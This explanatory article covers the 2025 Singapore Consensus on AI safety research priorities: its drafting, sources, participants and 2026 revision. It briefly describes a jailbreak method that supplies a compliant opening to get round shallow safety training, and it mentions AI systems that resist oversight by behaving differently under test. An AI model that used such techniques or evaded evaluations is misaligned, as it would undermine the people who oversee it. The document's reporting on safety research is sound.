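# The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI and the Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research Priorities

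## The conference and its background

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a research agenda listing the technical problems that scientists need to work on before people can rely on advanced AI systems to behave safely. It came out of a one-day meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries, organised the meeting with the support of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries took part, including the United States and China.

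IMDA released the text on 8 May 2025, twelve days after the meeting. In June a version credited to Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), the planning committee and contributing participants, was posted on arXiv, an open repository where computer scientists share papers. A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries, led to a revised edition dated July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the agenda into four parts instead of three. A companion report covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight.

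The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, although IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* places it in May. Song and colleagues give the April date both in their account of the process and under the group photograph, as does the state-backed Singapore AI Safety Institute in a notice of 8 May, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) already listed a time for every session when the organisers last updated it on 24 April. Whoever wrote the IMDA page probably took the month from the release of the Consensus. The page also dates the second meeting to 17 to 19 May 2026, whereas the minister, Josephine Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, opened what her ministry billed as the "Main Conference" on the 18th. Both may be right, since the 17th may have been a preliminary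 day.

IMDA billed the 2025 event as the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI): International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. It was the second Singapore Conference on AI and the first International Scientific Exchange. For 2026, IMDA kept only the International Scientific Exchange title.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI safety summit |
| 4–6 December 2023 | First Singapore Conference on AI, which ends with a list of 12 questions |
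| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul |
| Early 2025 | First International AI Safety Report |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 24–28 April 2025 | ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, meets in Singapore |
| **26 April 2025** | **The one-day meeting on AI safety in Singapore** |
| 8 May 2025 | IMDA releases the Singapore Consensus |
| June 2025 | The text appears on arXiv |
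| 18–19 May 2026 | Second meeting in Singapore |
| July 2026 | Date of the revised edition |

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner from the Montreal institute Mila, gave the keynote in the first hour. Three plenary sessions followed, on developing safe systems, assessing risk and controlling systems once they are running, with an hour of smaller groups after lunch. In five hours of discussion, which left little time for writing, more than 100 people commented on a draft that the planning committee had prepared. The three plenary sessions match the three parts of the published text, though the text puts risk assessment first.

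### What the participants meant by AI safety research

Song and colleagues limited their subject to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do them. This includes chatbots based on large language models, agents that operate a computer by themselves, and models that handle images, sound or a robot's movements. It excludes narrow systems, and Bengio and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

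Within that field, the agenda covers technical AI safety research, which Song and colleagues describe as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". One example is a paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues on why simple attacks undo the safety training of language models, which won one of the three top paper awards at ICLR (2025), held in Singapore the same week. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's answer, so an attacker who supplies a compliant opening can often get the model to complete the answer. When they trained the safe behaviour deeper into the answer, the models resisted some common attacks better. This makes refusals harder to get round but does not make a model more capable.

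The line is blurrier in other cases, since a more reliable agent is also a better product, and a company would pay for that research anyway. Song and colleagues offered their definitions as a record of their own usage and did not argue that they were better than anyone else's. They also wrote that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for AI safety.

The Singapore Consensus excludes AI policy research, so it takes no position on which laws governments should pass or who should pay when an AI system does harm. Governments disagree most about these questions, and leaving them out must have made agreement much easier.

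Several of the people at the meeting worked for AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test AI systems and study their risks. Unlike regulators, these institutes mainly produce evidence. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI) Social*, an invitation to a gathering during ICLR, gives the institute's mission as advancing the science of AI safety globally. Alongside its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, the institute lists a typical example of such work, a joint test with its South Korean counterpart. The two institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and observed how they handled sensitive data. Some agents completed the task but mishandled the data, so a tester who checks only for task completion will miss the problem.

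### The twelve questions of 2023

Singapore's communications ministry and the Smart Nation Group, a unit of the Prime Minister's Office, held the first Singapore Conference on AI with the Topos Institute, a research organisation, from 4 to 6 December 2023, sixteen months before the 2025 conference. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2023) told delegates from 16 countries that AI conferences were "a dime a dozen" and that she owed them an explanation for adding another. She said that no country can keep AI from crossing its borders, and that a small state with few workers has much to gain from the technology and wants a part in shaping it. She called the conference an experiment and said that, while other bodies were already working on governance and risk, Singapore would ask which questions, once answered, would allow progress on the rest.

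The 42 delegates started with a blank page. According to Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), they cut 170 candidate questions down to 12 through debate and indicative votes, and wrote a 74-page report in three days. For each question, they had to state their assumptions, word the question exactly, explain why it was fundamental, and name signs by which others could recognise progress, in that order. The organisers chose this format because they wanted people to agree on the problems before anyone promoted a solution. They knew that some delegates saw AI mainly as an opportunity and others as a threat, and that those who saw a threat disagreed about whether it was social and near or existential and further off.

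Safety took up about a third of the result. In MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), the ministry's announcement of the list, four of the 12 questions bear on it directly:

- how to ensure that AI models and systems are reliable and trustworthy;
- how to elicit the values to which people want to align AI, and build them in;
- how to mitigate both catastrophic risks and ongoing harms;
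- how to establish sound methods for evaluating AI safety.

The other questions cover education, scientific discovery, data sharing, disinformation, fair competition and the structure of governance. In the question on catastrophic risk, the delegates acknowledged their "diverse opinions" on how severe, likely and urgent the dangers are. In their foreword to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023), they called the list a best effort that did not necessarily represent the views of any participant or organiser.

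The 2025 text gives little support for the organisers' description of the discussions as building on the 2023 questions. The Singapore Consensus lists the sources of its research proposals, which are the International AI Safety Report and 13 others, including research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's institute. The 2023 questions are not on the list. The 2025 meeting did keep the 2023 way of working, in which a government invites experts, keeps them on a tightly defined task, and publishes what they agree on under a disclaimer that lets people from companies and state bodies put their names to it. Its scope was narrower, since it kept only the technical part of safety from the 2023 discussions and dropped the question about regulation.

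### The International AI Safety Report

The agenda's main source was the International AI Safety Report, a review in which independent experts, chaired by Bengio, gather the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how well the known safeguards work. Teo had mentioned the project in a December 2023 speech as a "State of the Science" report that was to follow from the British summit a month earlier. The UK's technology department and its AI Safety Institute published the first full edition in early 2025, and Song and colleagues counted 33 governments backing it. The report is intended for governments and their advisers but does not tell them what to do, as Australia's Department of Industry notes of the second edition in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

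A review of this kind can establish that a safeguard is weak, but it does not rank the experiments that might produce a better one. The Singapore meeting set out to fill that gap. Bengio's keynote was titled "International AI Safety Report & Upcoming Research Directions", and in the 2026 edition of the report he and his colleagues call the Consensus an "agenda-focused complement" to the review. Both projects are organised around defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm.

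### Paris

The political setting was much less friendly. The British summit of November 2023 had been small and focused on safety, with 100 people from 30 countries. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the French government put "action" in the title of its own summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and made investment and adoption the main themes. Bengio's review had come out only a week earlier, but the leaders gave it little attention in their speeches. Days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

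Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Hallam (2025) reported their reasons in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said American AI must stay free of "ideological bias". A spokesman for the British prime minister said the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because the declaration was so vague.

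Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who belongs to that institute, sat on the planning committee in Singapore. When the Consensus appeared, he told Davies that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore's government had been clever to show otherwise (*There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*).

Tegmark had a point about Paris. The United States objected to regulation and to what it saw as ideology, and the United Kingdom objected partly because it thought the declaration was too weak on security. Neither refusal concerned the science, so the missing signatures are poor evidence about whether researchers agree on which safety problems need work. But Tegmark also spoke of a consensus between governments and companies, which the Singapore Consensus does not establish. Its contributors took part in their individual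 capacities and did not commit any government or employer. Tegmark was also not a neutral observer, since he had helped plan the meeting.

The Paris summit probably did not cause the Singapore meeting. The two were only ten weeks apart, and the organisers name the 2023 questions and the International AI Safety Report as their starting points without mentioning the summit. Davies does present the meeting as Singapore choosing not to wait for the next summit, in India in 2026. Paris certainly changed how people read the result. By May 2025, they saw a list of research topics that might have seemed routine in 2024 as evidence that Americans and Chinese could still agree on something in AI.

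### A Saturday in the middle of ICLR

The timing also shaped the meeting, which took place on 26 April 2025, during the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR, one of the main yearly gatherings of deep learning researchers, met at the Singapore EXPO convention centre from 24 to 28 April. According to its fact sheet, it had 11,039 participants from 85 countries, all but 604 of them in person. The largest groups came from the United States (2,172) and China (1,946), which together made up more than a third of the total.

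This arrangement helped the host bring American and Chinese scientists together. Researchers from both countries already had flights, visas and a professional reason to be in the city. Attending took one day, and nobody had to justify a special trip to an employer or a ministry to discuss AI safety with people from a rival country. Getting more than 100 people to cross the world for five hours of discussion would have been much harder. The arrangement probably also drew more people who build and study models, which suited an agenda that left policy out.

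The organisers did not mention ICLR in their programme or in their summary of the day, so the evidence that they chose the date to coincide with it is circumstantial. The non-profit FAR.AI did advertise its *Singapore Alignment Workshop*, on 23 April, as "held around ICLR 2025". Its co-founder Adam Gleave served on the workshop's programme committee and also contributed to the Consensus. ICLR honoured work by two members of the Singapore planning committee that week. Bengio was recognised for a paper from a decade earlier on the attention mechanism that modern language models depend on, and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley for a method of tracing how much each piece of training data contributes to a model. A researcher could attend ICLR at the EXPO on Thursday and Friday, the safety meeting on Saturday, and ICLR's workshops on Sunday.

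## How the text was drafted and agreed

The 2023 delegates had started without a draft, but in 2025 the organisers gave participants a consultation draft. Because there was so little time for discussion, whoever wrote that draft probably had most of the influence over what the agenda would cover.

The Expert Planning Committee drafted the text. Its eight members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Max Tegmark of MIT. Tegmark was also one of five writing coordinators, along with Sören Mindermann of the International AI Safety Report, Stephen Casper of MIT, and two IMDA officials, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee.

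### What went into the draft

Besides the International AI Safety Report, Song and colleagues name 13 sources, which fall into four groups:

- **Company agendas:** Anthropic's recommended research directions, OpenAI's account of how it thinks about safety and alignment, and Google DeepMind's approach to technical AGI safety.
- **Government documents:** the UK institute's priority areas for its Challenge Fund, and guidelines on managing misuse risk from NIST, the US standards agency.
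- **Surveys and position papers:** work led by Anwar, Hendrycks, Ji, Li and Reuel, and a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio and others on managing extreme AI risks.
- **Catalogues of risk:** MIT's AI Risk Repository, and a 2021 paper by Weidinger and others on the harms of language models.

NIST's guidelines describe how developers should manage misuse, and the MIT repository lists risks, so neither is a research agenda. To merge them with the other documents, the writers had to turn each risk or recommended practice into a problem scientists could work on and place it under assessment, development or control.

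The sources also used the same words in different senses. A common definition of "alignment" covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists do not know what goals or values, if any, today's models have. Song and colleagues observed that researchers in practice work on behaviour, and emphasised it too. Their glossary also covers "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Debating those definitions could easily have taken the whole day, but they claimed only to record their own usage, so nobody had to settle them.

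All five company and government documents among the 13 come from the United States or the United Kingdom. Chinese work entered mainly through the surveys led by Ji and Li, whose authors were mostly based in China.

The drafters were also partly merging their own work. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, he, Song and Mindermann co-wrote the *Science* article, and Casper co-wrote Reuel's survey. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and people who knew the sources well could work fast. But it affected the agenda, which twice recommends research on how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, both times citing an April 2025 paper that Tegmark wrote with Joshua Engels and others at MIT. The recommendation may be a good one, but adding a promising topic to a list took nothing away from the other contributors, so they had little reason to object.

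### From the draft to the published text

The Singapore Conference on AI set aside its last hour for a summary of key takeaways and closing remarks. Song and colleagues report that the text went through "several rounds of updates" in response to participants' written and in-person comments. They say they tried to include the research topics and terminology that people suggested, but not how many comments they received or which ones they rejected.

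The published version shows signs of IMDA's quick release. The reference list includes an Anthropic post dated 24 April, two days before the meeting, so the writers were still adding material on or after that date. Some works cited in the body, including a survey by Delaney, are missing from the reference list.

The caption to the diagram of the three areas contains a more telling error. Song and colleagues write there that an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons belongs to area 2 if the language model alone counts as the system, and to area 1 if the filter counts as part of the system. But area 1 in the published numbering is risk assessment, which doesn't include blocking questions. The example works if development is area 1 and control is area 2, so the writers seem to have reordered the agenda at least once and missed this sentence.

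### What "consensus" meant

Song and colleagues describe the document as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers" but do not say how broad the consensus was. Singapore AISI went a little further, announcing that the participants had come together to "identify and demonstrate consensus" on research priorities.

There is no sign that anyone voted. The programme had no slot for adopting a text, and the account of the process mentions no ballot, signatures or procedure for recording dissent. A topic group could have held an informal show of hands without leaving a record, but nobody has claimed that one did. The 2023 delegates had needed indicative votes to shorten their list, whereas the 2025 writers were mostly collecting topics, which does not require a vote.

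Song and colleagues introduce the people named at the front of the document as conference participants who "contributed to this Singapore Consensus process". Being listed therefore means that a person took part, but not necessarily that they read the final version or agreed with all of it. Because everyone spoke as an individual, the list is even weaker evidence of their employers' views.

The closest thing to recorded dissent concerns loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on how far experts differ about its likelihood over the next several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. They argue that this disagreement is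 itself a reason to study the risk.

Much of the agreement in Singapore was possible because people who disagree about how dangerous something is can often still agree that better measurements would help. But someone who finds loss of control implausible may accept including research on it in a long document and still not want to spend much money on it.

### Two other ways to show that experts agree

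The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has a far more demanding procedure. Scientists write its reports, and delegates of the member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists who wrote the underlying report attend and can resist wording the evidence does not support.

This shows political acceptance. A government that has approved a sentence about warming cannot easily claim later that it was only the scientists' opinion. But negotiation is slow, and a delegation can hold out for vaguer wording, so the final sentence may be weaker than the scientists would have liked. IPCC reports also give confidence levels for their main findings, which lets a reader tell a well-supported claim from a tentative one. The Singapore text has no such levels, and "broad consensus" applies equally to every paragraph.

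In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Each of them publicly accepted that exact wording, which the contributors in Singapore are not known to have done for the Consensus.

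The one-sentence statement does not give a laboratory guidance on what to work on next. People may have signed it for different reasons, and the list of signers does not show how many others declined. Song and colleagues cite it in their passage on expert disagreement, although it records only one side of that disagreement.

The Singapore procedure produced about thirty pages of detail in under two weeks, but it did not establish which contributors accept which claims. The result is evidence that people from rival companies and countries were willing to work on one text and be named in it. Not requiring contributors to endorse every paragraph was an advantage for a host trying to bring American and Chinese participants together, because contributors could truthfully say they had never endorsed a paragraph they disliked. If governments had needed to approve the text line by line, they would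 probably not have agreed on one so soon after the dispute over the Paris declaration.

### Does a list of everything set priorities?

The 2025 Singapore Consensus lists about two dozen numbered topics, from benchmarks to societal resilience, and calls for more work under most of them. It does not rank the topics, estimate what each would cost, or indicate which could wait. It also gives no rule for leaving out a technical topic that concerns the safety of general-purpose AI. A funder with money for three projects could use the list to justify almost any three. A sceptic can therefore argue that the text does not set priorities, although the word is in its title and the organisers said on the conference website that participants had come to "collectively articulate and set priorities".

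A few remarks come close to a ranking. Song and colleagues call quantitative risk assessment "an important open area". They also say that researchers neglect "model organisms", which are AI models given a deliberate flaw to test whether safety methods can find or fix it. The claim about neglect is the most useful kind for a funder because it compares a topic's importance with the effort going into it, but their evidence for it is the Delaney survey, which is missing from the references.

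IMDA officials defended the document in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. They wrote that it is "not merely a list of ideas" but a response to the worry that AI capabilities are outpacing people's ability to evaluate and govern them. That worry is a reason to write a research agenda, but it does not help anyone choose between the items on it.

A better defence of leaving the list unranked is that ranking would have destroyed the agreement. To decide whether research on controlling very capable AI should come before research on misinformation, people need some view of how likely and how bad each danger is, and the experts disagree most about this. An unranked list also gives researchers in different countries a shared vocabulary, and it gives a scientist who wants money for an obscure topic something to point to.

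The 2026 edition supports this reading. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" but also say that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. Both statements can be true if people agreed about what belongs on the list and disagreed about its order. The sceptic is therefore right about the title, though a list of the field's research problems can be useful even without an agreed order.

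### The 2026 procedure

IMDA convened the second meeting to update the Consensus and "identify new priorities". Some of the consultation took place outside that meeting, including at a workshop in Singapore called *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, ran the workshop with the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and IMDA supported it. The organisers asked what was working in the 2025 text, what was missing, and what the next edition should emphasise. The event page listed 38 people as attending, and newcomers to the Consensus were welcome.

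A steering committee of 14 replaced the planning committee. All eight original members stayed, and the six new members included Wan Sie Lee of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A secretariat of seven ran the process, with four people from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute. Casper and Mindermann returned as lead writers, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI joined them.

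Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 drafting in almost the same words as in 2025, including several rounds of updates and the "points of broad consensus". One difference is that the planning committee produced the draft in 2025, while in 2026 the steering committee received it for comment along with the participants, so the lead writers probably did more of the drafting.

The meeting lasted two days instead of one, and the text was published in July, at least six weeks later. In that time the writers added new work, such as Dai and colleagues' June 2026 study of posts on a ChatGPT forum. Participants could not have discussed the published version of that study at the meeting in May.

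Bringing in Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute gave IMDA more staff and better contacts in both China and the West. It also gave people from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk a role in the process. This matters more in 2026 because the new edition contains opinions that go beyond research topics. Bengio and colleagues write that framing AI progress as an "adversarial race between global powers" is not in the interest of any nation's population, and that safety research will achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. These are political judgements, and although many contributors may well agree with them, there was no vote or signature. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the contributors, who include employees of American and Chinese AI companies, would publicly endorse them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people from only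 some parts of the world wrote the report, and that they wrote it in English.

For the companion report on AI agents, the writers consulted participants and outside reviewers, and also tested agreement by comparing what AI developers say they do with the standards, laws and official guidance of several jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. They counted it as a signal of convergence when several sources had independently adopted or recommended the same practice.

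This is better evidence than a lack of objections at a conference, because a company that limits what its agents can access has given something up to do so. However, much of the evidence comes from the developers' own documents, and companies copy each other, so the sources may be less independent than they seem. The paper calls its findings exploratory and reports less convergence on agents than in older areas of AI risk.

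### Three critical priorities and seven policy areas

The 2026 edition goes part of the way towards answering the sceptic. Bengio and colleagues single out three research priorities as critical, given the developments of the past year:

- preventing misuse, and making society more resilient to it, as incidents grow in areas such as cyberattacks and sexual abuse material;
- making open-weight models safer, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and modify, now that these are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones;
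- developing evaluations and control methods that still work when an AI system resists oversight, for instance by behaving differently when it detects a test.

A list of three is much more useful than a list of two dozen, though the three items are broad. The report refers readers interested only in misuse to three of its four parts. The criterion is also narrow, since it favors whatever changed in the past twelve months. A slow-moving problem that mattered just as much a year ago, such as proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, is unlikely to make the list.

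Bengio and colleagues also sorted the research by the problems officials deal with. They intend the seven areas to inform research funding, technical standards and international coordination, but insist that the result is not a policy document.

| Policy area | Aim | Examples of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Keep testing and defence ahead of attackers | Harder tests of AI's offensive skills; faster patching of vulnerabilities |
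| Biological and chemical security | Stop models from helping to develop weapons, and keep such help from novices | Studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities; screening of DNA synthesis orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Spread existing safeguards and make them hard to strip out | Shared filters for training data; standards for detection and watermarking |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Detect harm to vulnerable users before and after release | Tests for models that reinforce harmful beliefs; gradual rollouts modelled on clinical trials |
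| AI agents in the economy | Remove the reliability and security problems that hold back adoption | Controlled environments that contain an agent's mistakes; defences against hidden instructions |
| Open-weight models | Manage models that nobody can recall after release | Testing what a model can do after deliberate retraining for harm; durable removal of dangerous knowledge |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Keep AI systems controllable as developers use AI to supervise AI | Evaluations that a model cannot fool; checks on the supervising systems |

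Five other topics recur across the areas: agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers, safety procedures inside organisations, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets.

The table doesn't rank its items by importance, but the section numbers attached to each item allow a rough count. The section on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, which covers tools for tracking models, agents and AI-generated content, appears under six of the seven areas. The section on evaluating AI systems appears under five, and the section on truthfulness and honesty under none. This count measures how many problems a line of research could help with, not how urgent it is, but a funder could use it as a starting point.

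In the entry on child safety, Bengio and colleagues say that the science is comparatively mature and that the main constraint is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. This is an unusual admission for a research agenda, because it implies that a lack of research is not the main problem. They also think developers could have prevented several recent incidents with methods that already existed.

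The order of the list matters more now that the research it ranks may receive funding. Teo told the May 2026 meeting that the government was encouraged by offers to fund research projects prioritised through the Consensus. Those funders can see from the 2026 edition which problems its contributors consider most pressing this year, but they will still have to work out how much others are already spending on each one and how likely the work is to succeed.

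## Who took part

Nobody voted on the Consensus or signed it, so the list of contributors at the front is the best evidence of whose views went into it. The text that Singapore AISI announced on 8 May 2025 lists 113 people, counting each of the five writing coordinators once, though their names appear more than once.

Other documents give different totals. The organisers put attendance at "more than 100". The participants page of the Singapore Conference on AI (2025) also differs slightly from the names in the text. Joey Zhou of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, is listed on the page but not in the text, and may have attended without commenting on the draft.

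The version posted on arXiv in June gives 88 authors. Two IMDA officials, Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred, appear twice in that author field, so the true number is 86. All of them were already on the May list of the text Singapore AISI had announced, which means that 27 contributors did not become authors. The losses were uneven:

| Kind of institution | Contributors, May 2025 | Not among the authors, June 2025 |
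|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 46 | 6 |
| Non-profits | 27 | 5 |
| Governments, safety institutes and international bodies | 21 | 9 |
| AI developers | 11 | 4 |
| Other companies | 8 | 3 |

Both people from Japan's AI safety institute dropped out, which left no authors from Japanese institutions. Two of the three people from the UK institute also dropped out, as did the only contributors from Anthropic, Meta and the OECD. Song and colleagues do not explain this. Officials and company staff often need permission to publish a paper, which would fit the pattern, though some people may have missed an email.

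### The count by country

The table below counts each person once, under the first institution beside their name, and assigns each institution to the country of its head office. The exception is Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London. The table counts its four contributors under the United States because the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jong LEE* (2025) places one of the company's engineers there. Counting them under the United Kingdom would give the United States 37 people and the United Kingdom 16.

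An "AI developer" here is a company that trains its own general-purpose models. Public laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory count as research institutes, even though some also train models. Four people are not assigned a country because their organisations work across borders or have no obvious home country. Two are from the Safe AI Forum, one is from The Future Society and one is from the investment firm 1infinity Ventures.

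| Country of institution | Universities and research institutes | AI developers | Other companies | Governments and safety institutes | Non-profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 41 |
| Singapore | 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 21 |
| China | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
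| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EU and OECD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No country assigned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **46** | **11** | **8** | **21** | **27** | **113** |

American and Chinese institutions together account for 56 of the 113, and American and British institutions for 53. The American and British governments had refused to sign the Paris declaration ten weeks before the conference.

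The table lists ten countries, but the organisers counted 11 and did not name them. The missing one may be Chile, since Nayat Sanchez-Pi works for both Inria, the French computer science institute, and its Chilean branch. It may equally be Belgium, where the EU's AI Office has its headquarters, or the home country of one of the four people with no country listed.

The Expert Planning Committee wrote the consultation draft. Three of its eight members work at American universities, two at Tsinghua in Beijing, two at Mila in Montreal and one in Singapore. A quarter of the committee came from Chinese institutions, compared with about an eighth of the contributors. All eight members are academics rather than company or government employees.

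### The American companies

The list includes 11 people from six American developers: four from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They varied a great deal in seniority and in the kind of work they did, so the group was less weighty than the company names make it look.

OpenAI sent Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems (Singapore Conference on AI, *Johannes HEIDECKE*, 2025), and the researcher Adam Kalai. Of the company employees who contributed, Heidecke was the best placed to put any of the agenda into practice. Microsoft's two contributors, Besmira Nushi and Vidhisha Balachandran, were both from its research arm. Erik Jones was Anthropic's contributor. Google DeepMind's group included Noah Goodman, a well-known cognitive scientist, and Jong Lee, a software engineer. Meta's only contributor, Elizabeth Hilbert, was a product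 policy manager for generative AI (Singapore Conference on AI, *Elizabeth HILBERT*, 2025), although the agenda excludes policy.

Of the six developers, Elon Musk's xAI has the weakest case for being counted. The only person listed for it is Dan Hendrycks, whose main job was executive director of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he advised both xAI and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Time also describes him as xAI's safety adviser. He is counted with the developers because the list gives xAI as his affiliation. If he were counted under the Center for AI Safety instead, the list would have five developers.

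### The Chinese institutions

Tsinghua University had eight contributors, the most of any institution on the list, followed by MIT with six. The Tsinghua group included the two committee members, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. Of the other six, five listed only the university as their affiliation, and Jingyu Wang was from its institute for the international governance of AI.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had two people each, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had one, Juntao Dai. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is among the Chinese scientists best known abroad for work on AI ethics. Jingren Wang, from the Shanghai laboratory, was a policy researcher, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jingren WANG* (2025). The remaining two, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, came from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that later helped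 run the 2026 process.

The table lists no Chinese participants from ministries or regulators, but Tsinghua is a public university, the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body, and both AI laboratories have state backing. Among the US participants listed, the largest group worked for independent non-profits, and as many came from companies as from universities. The Americans included people who build and sell the leading American models, while the Chinese were mostly scientists at state-funded institutions, who could discuss the research but could not speak about the practices of Chinese companies.

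### The public bodies

Of the 21 officials, eight were Singaporean. Most of the other 13 came from safety institutes or bodies close to them. The UK institute had three people, Japan's and South Korea's had two each, and France's had one, Agnès Delaborde, from the national testing laboratory that is part of the institute. Japan's delegation was one of the more senior ones because it included Akiko Murakami, whom IMDA had billed as the Japanese institute's executive director at a 2024 event. The EU's AI Office, the OECD, the Dutch economics ministry and the UK's research funding agency ARIA sent one person each.

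Some of these people had reasons to attend beyond their work for their employers. Freya Hempleman of the UK institute was international lead in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report (Singapore Conference on AI, *Freya HEMPLEMAN*, 2025), so she was there partly as a colleague of Bengio and Mindermann.

A participant listed as an academic may also have held an official role. Nitarshan Rajkumar is listed under the University of Cambridge, where he was a doctoral student. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Nitarshan RAJKUMAR* (2025) adds that he was a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI and had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising a British minister. The table counts him as a British academic. Perhaps a dozen people could be moved between columns on similar grounds, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between the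 totals.

### Who was missing in 2025

No US federal agency appears on the list. The only American public body is New York City's technology office, whose director of AI and machine learning, Jiahao Chen, attended, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jiahao CHEN* (2025). In 2024, by contrast, IMDA had billed Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as a remote guest at its ATxAI event, on the same programme as a vice president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. By April 2025 a new administration was in office in Washington and had just objected to the Paris declaration. The federal government's only visible contribution to the Consensus was the NIST guidelines on misuse.

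Chinese commercial developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which train some of the most widely used Chinese models, were missing too. None of the 15 people from Chinese institutions worked for a company. Travel is unlikely to explain this. ICLR was in Singapore that week (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*), and people from China were one of the largest groups there. The lists record only who took part, so they don't show whether the companies were not invited or declined.

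Eleven participants came from American developers and none from Chinese ones, which mattered for the substance of the agenda. Song and colleagues argue that competing developers have reason to share some safety research. The participants could test that argument between OpenAI and Google, but not between OpenAI and Alibaba.

Almost no contributors were based in the global South, unless one counts China, which often describes itself as a developing country. No contributor's main institution is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country on the list. The closest to an exception is Sanchez-Pi, who holds posts at Inria Chile and a French-Chilean AI centre. IMDA officials wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the conference had brought together "the best global minds across geographies", which is true of North America, Europe and East Asia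 but not of most of the global South.

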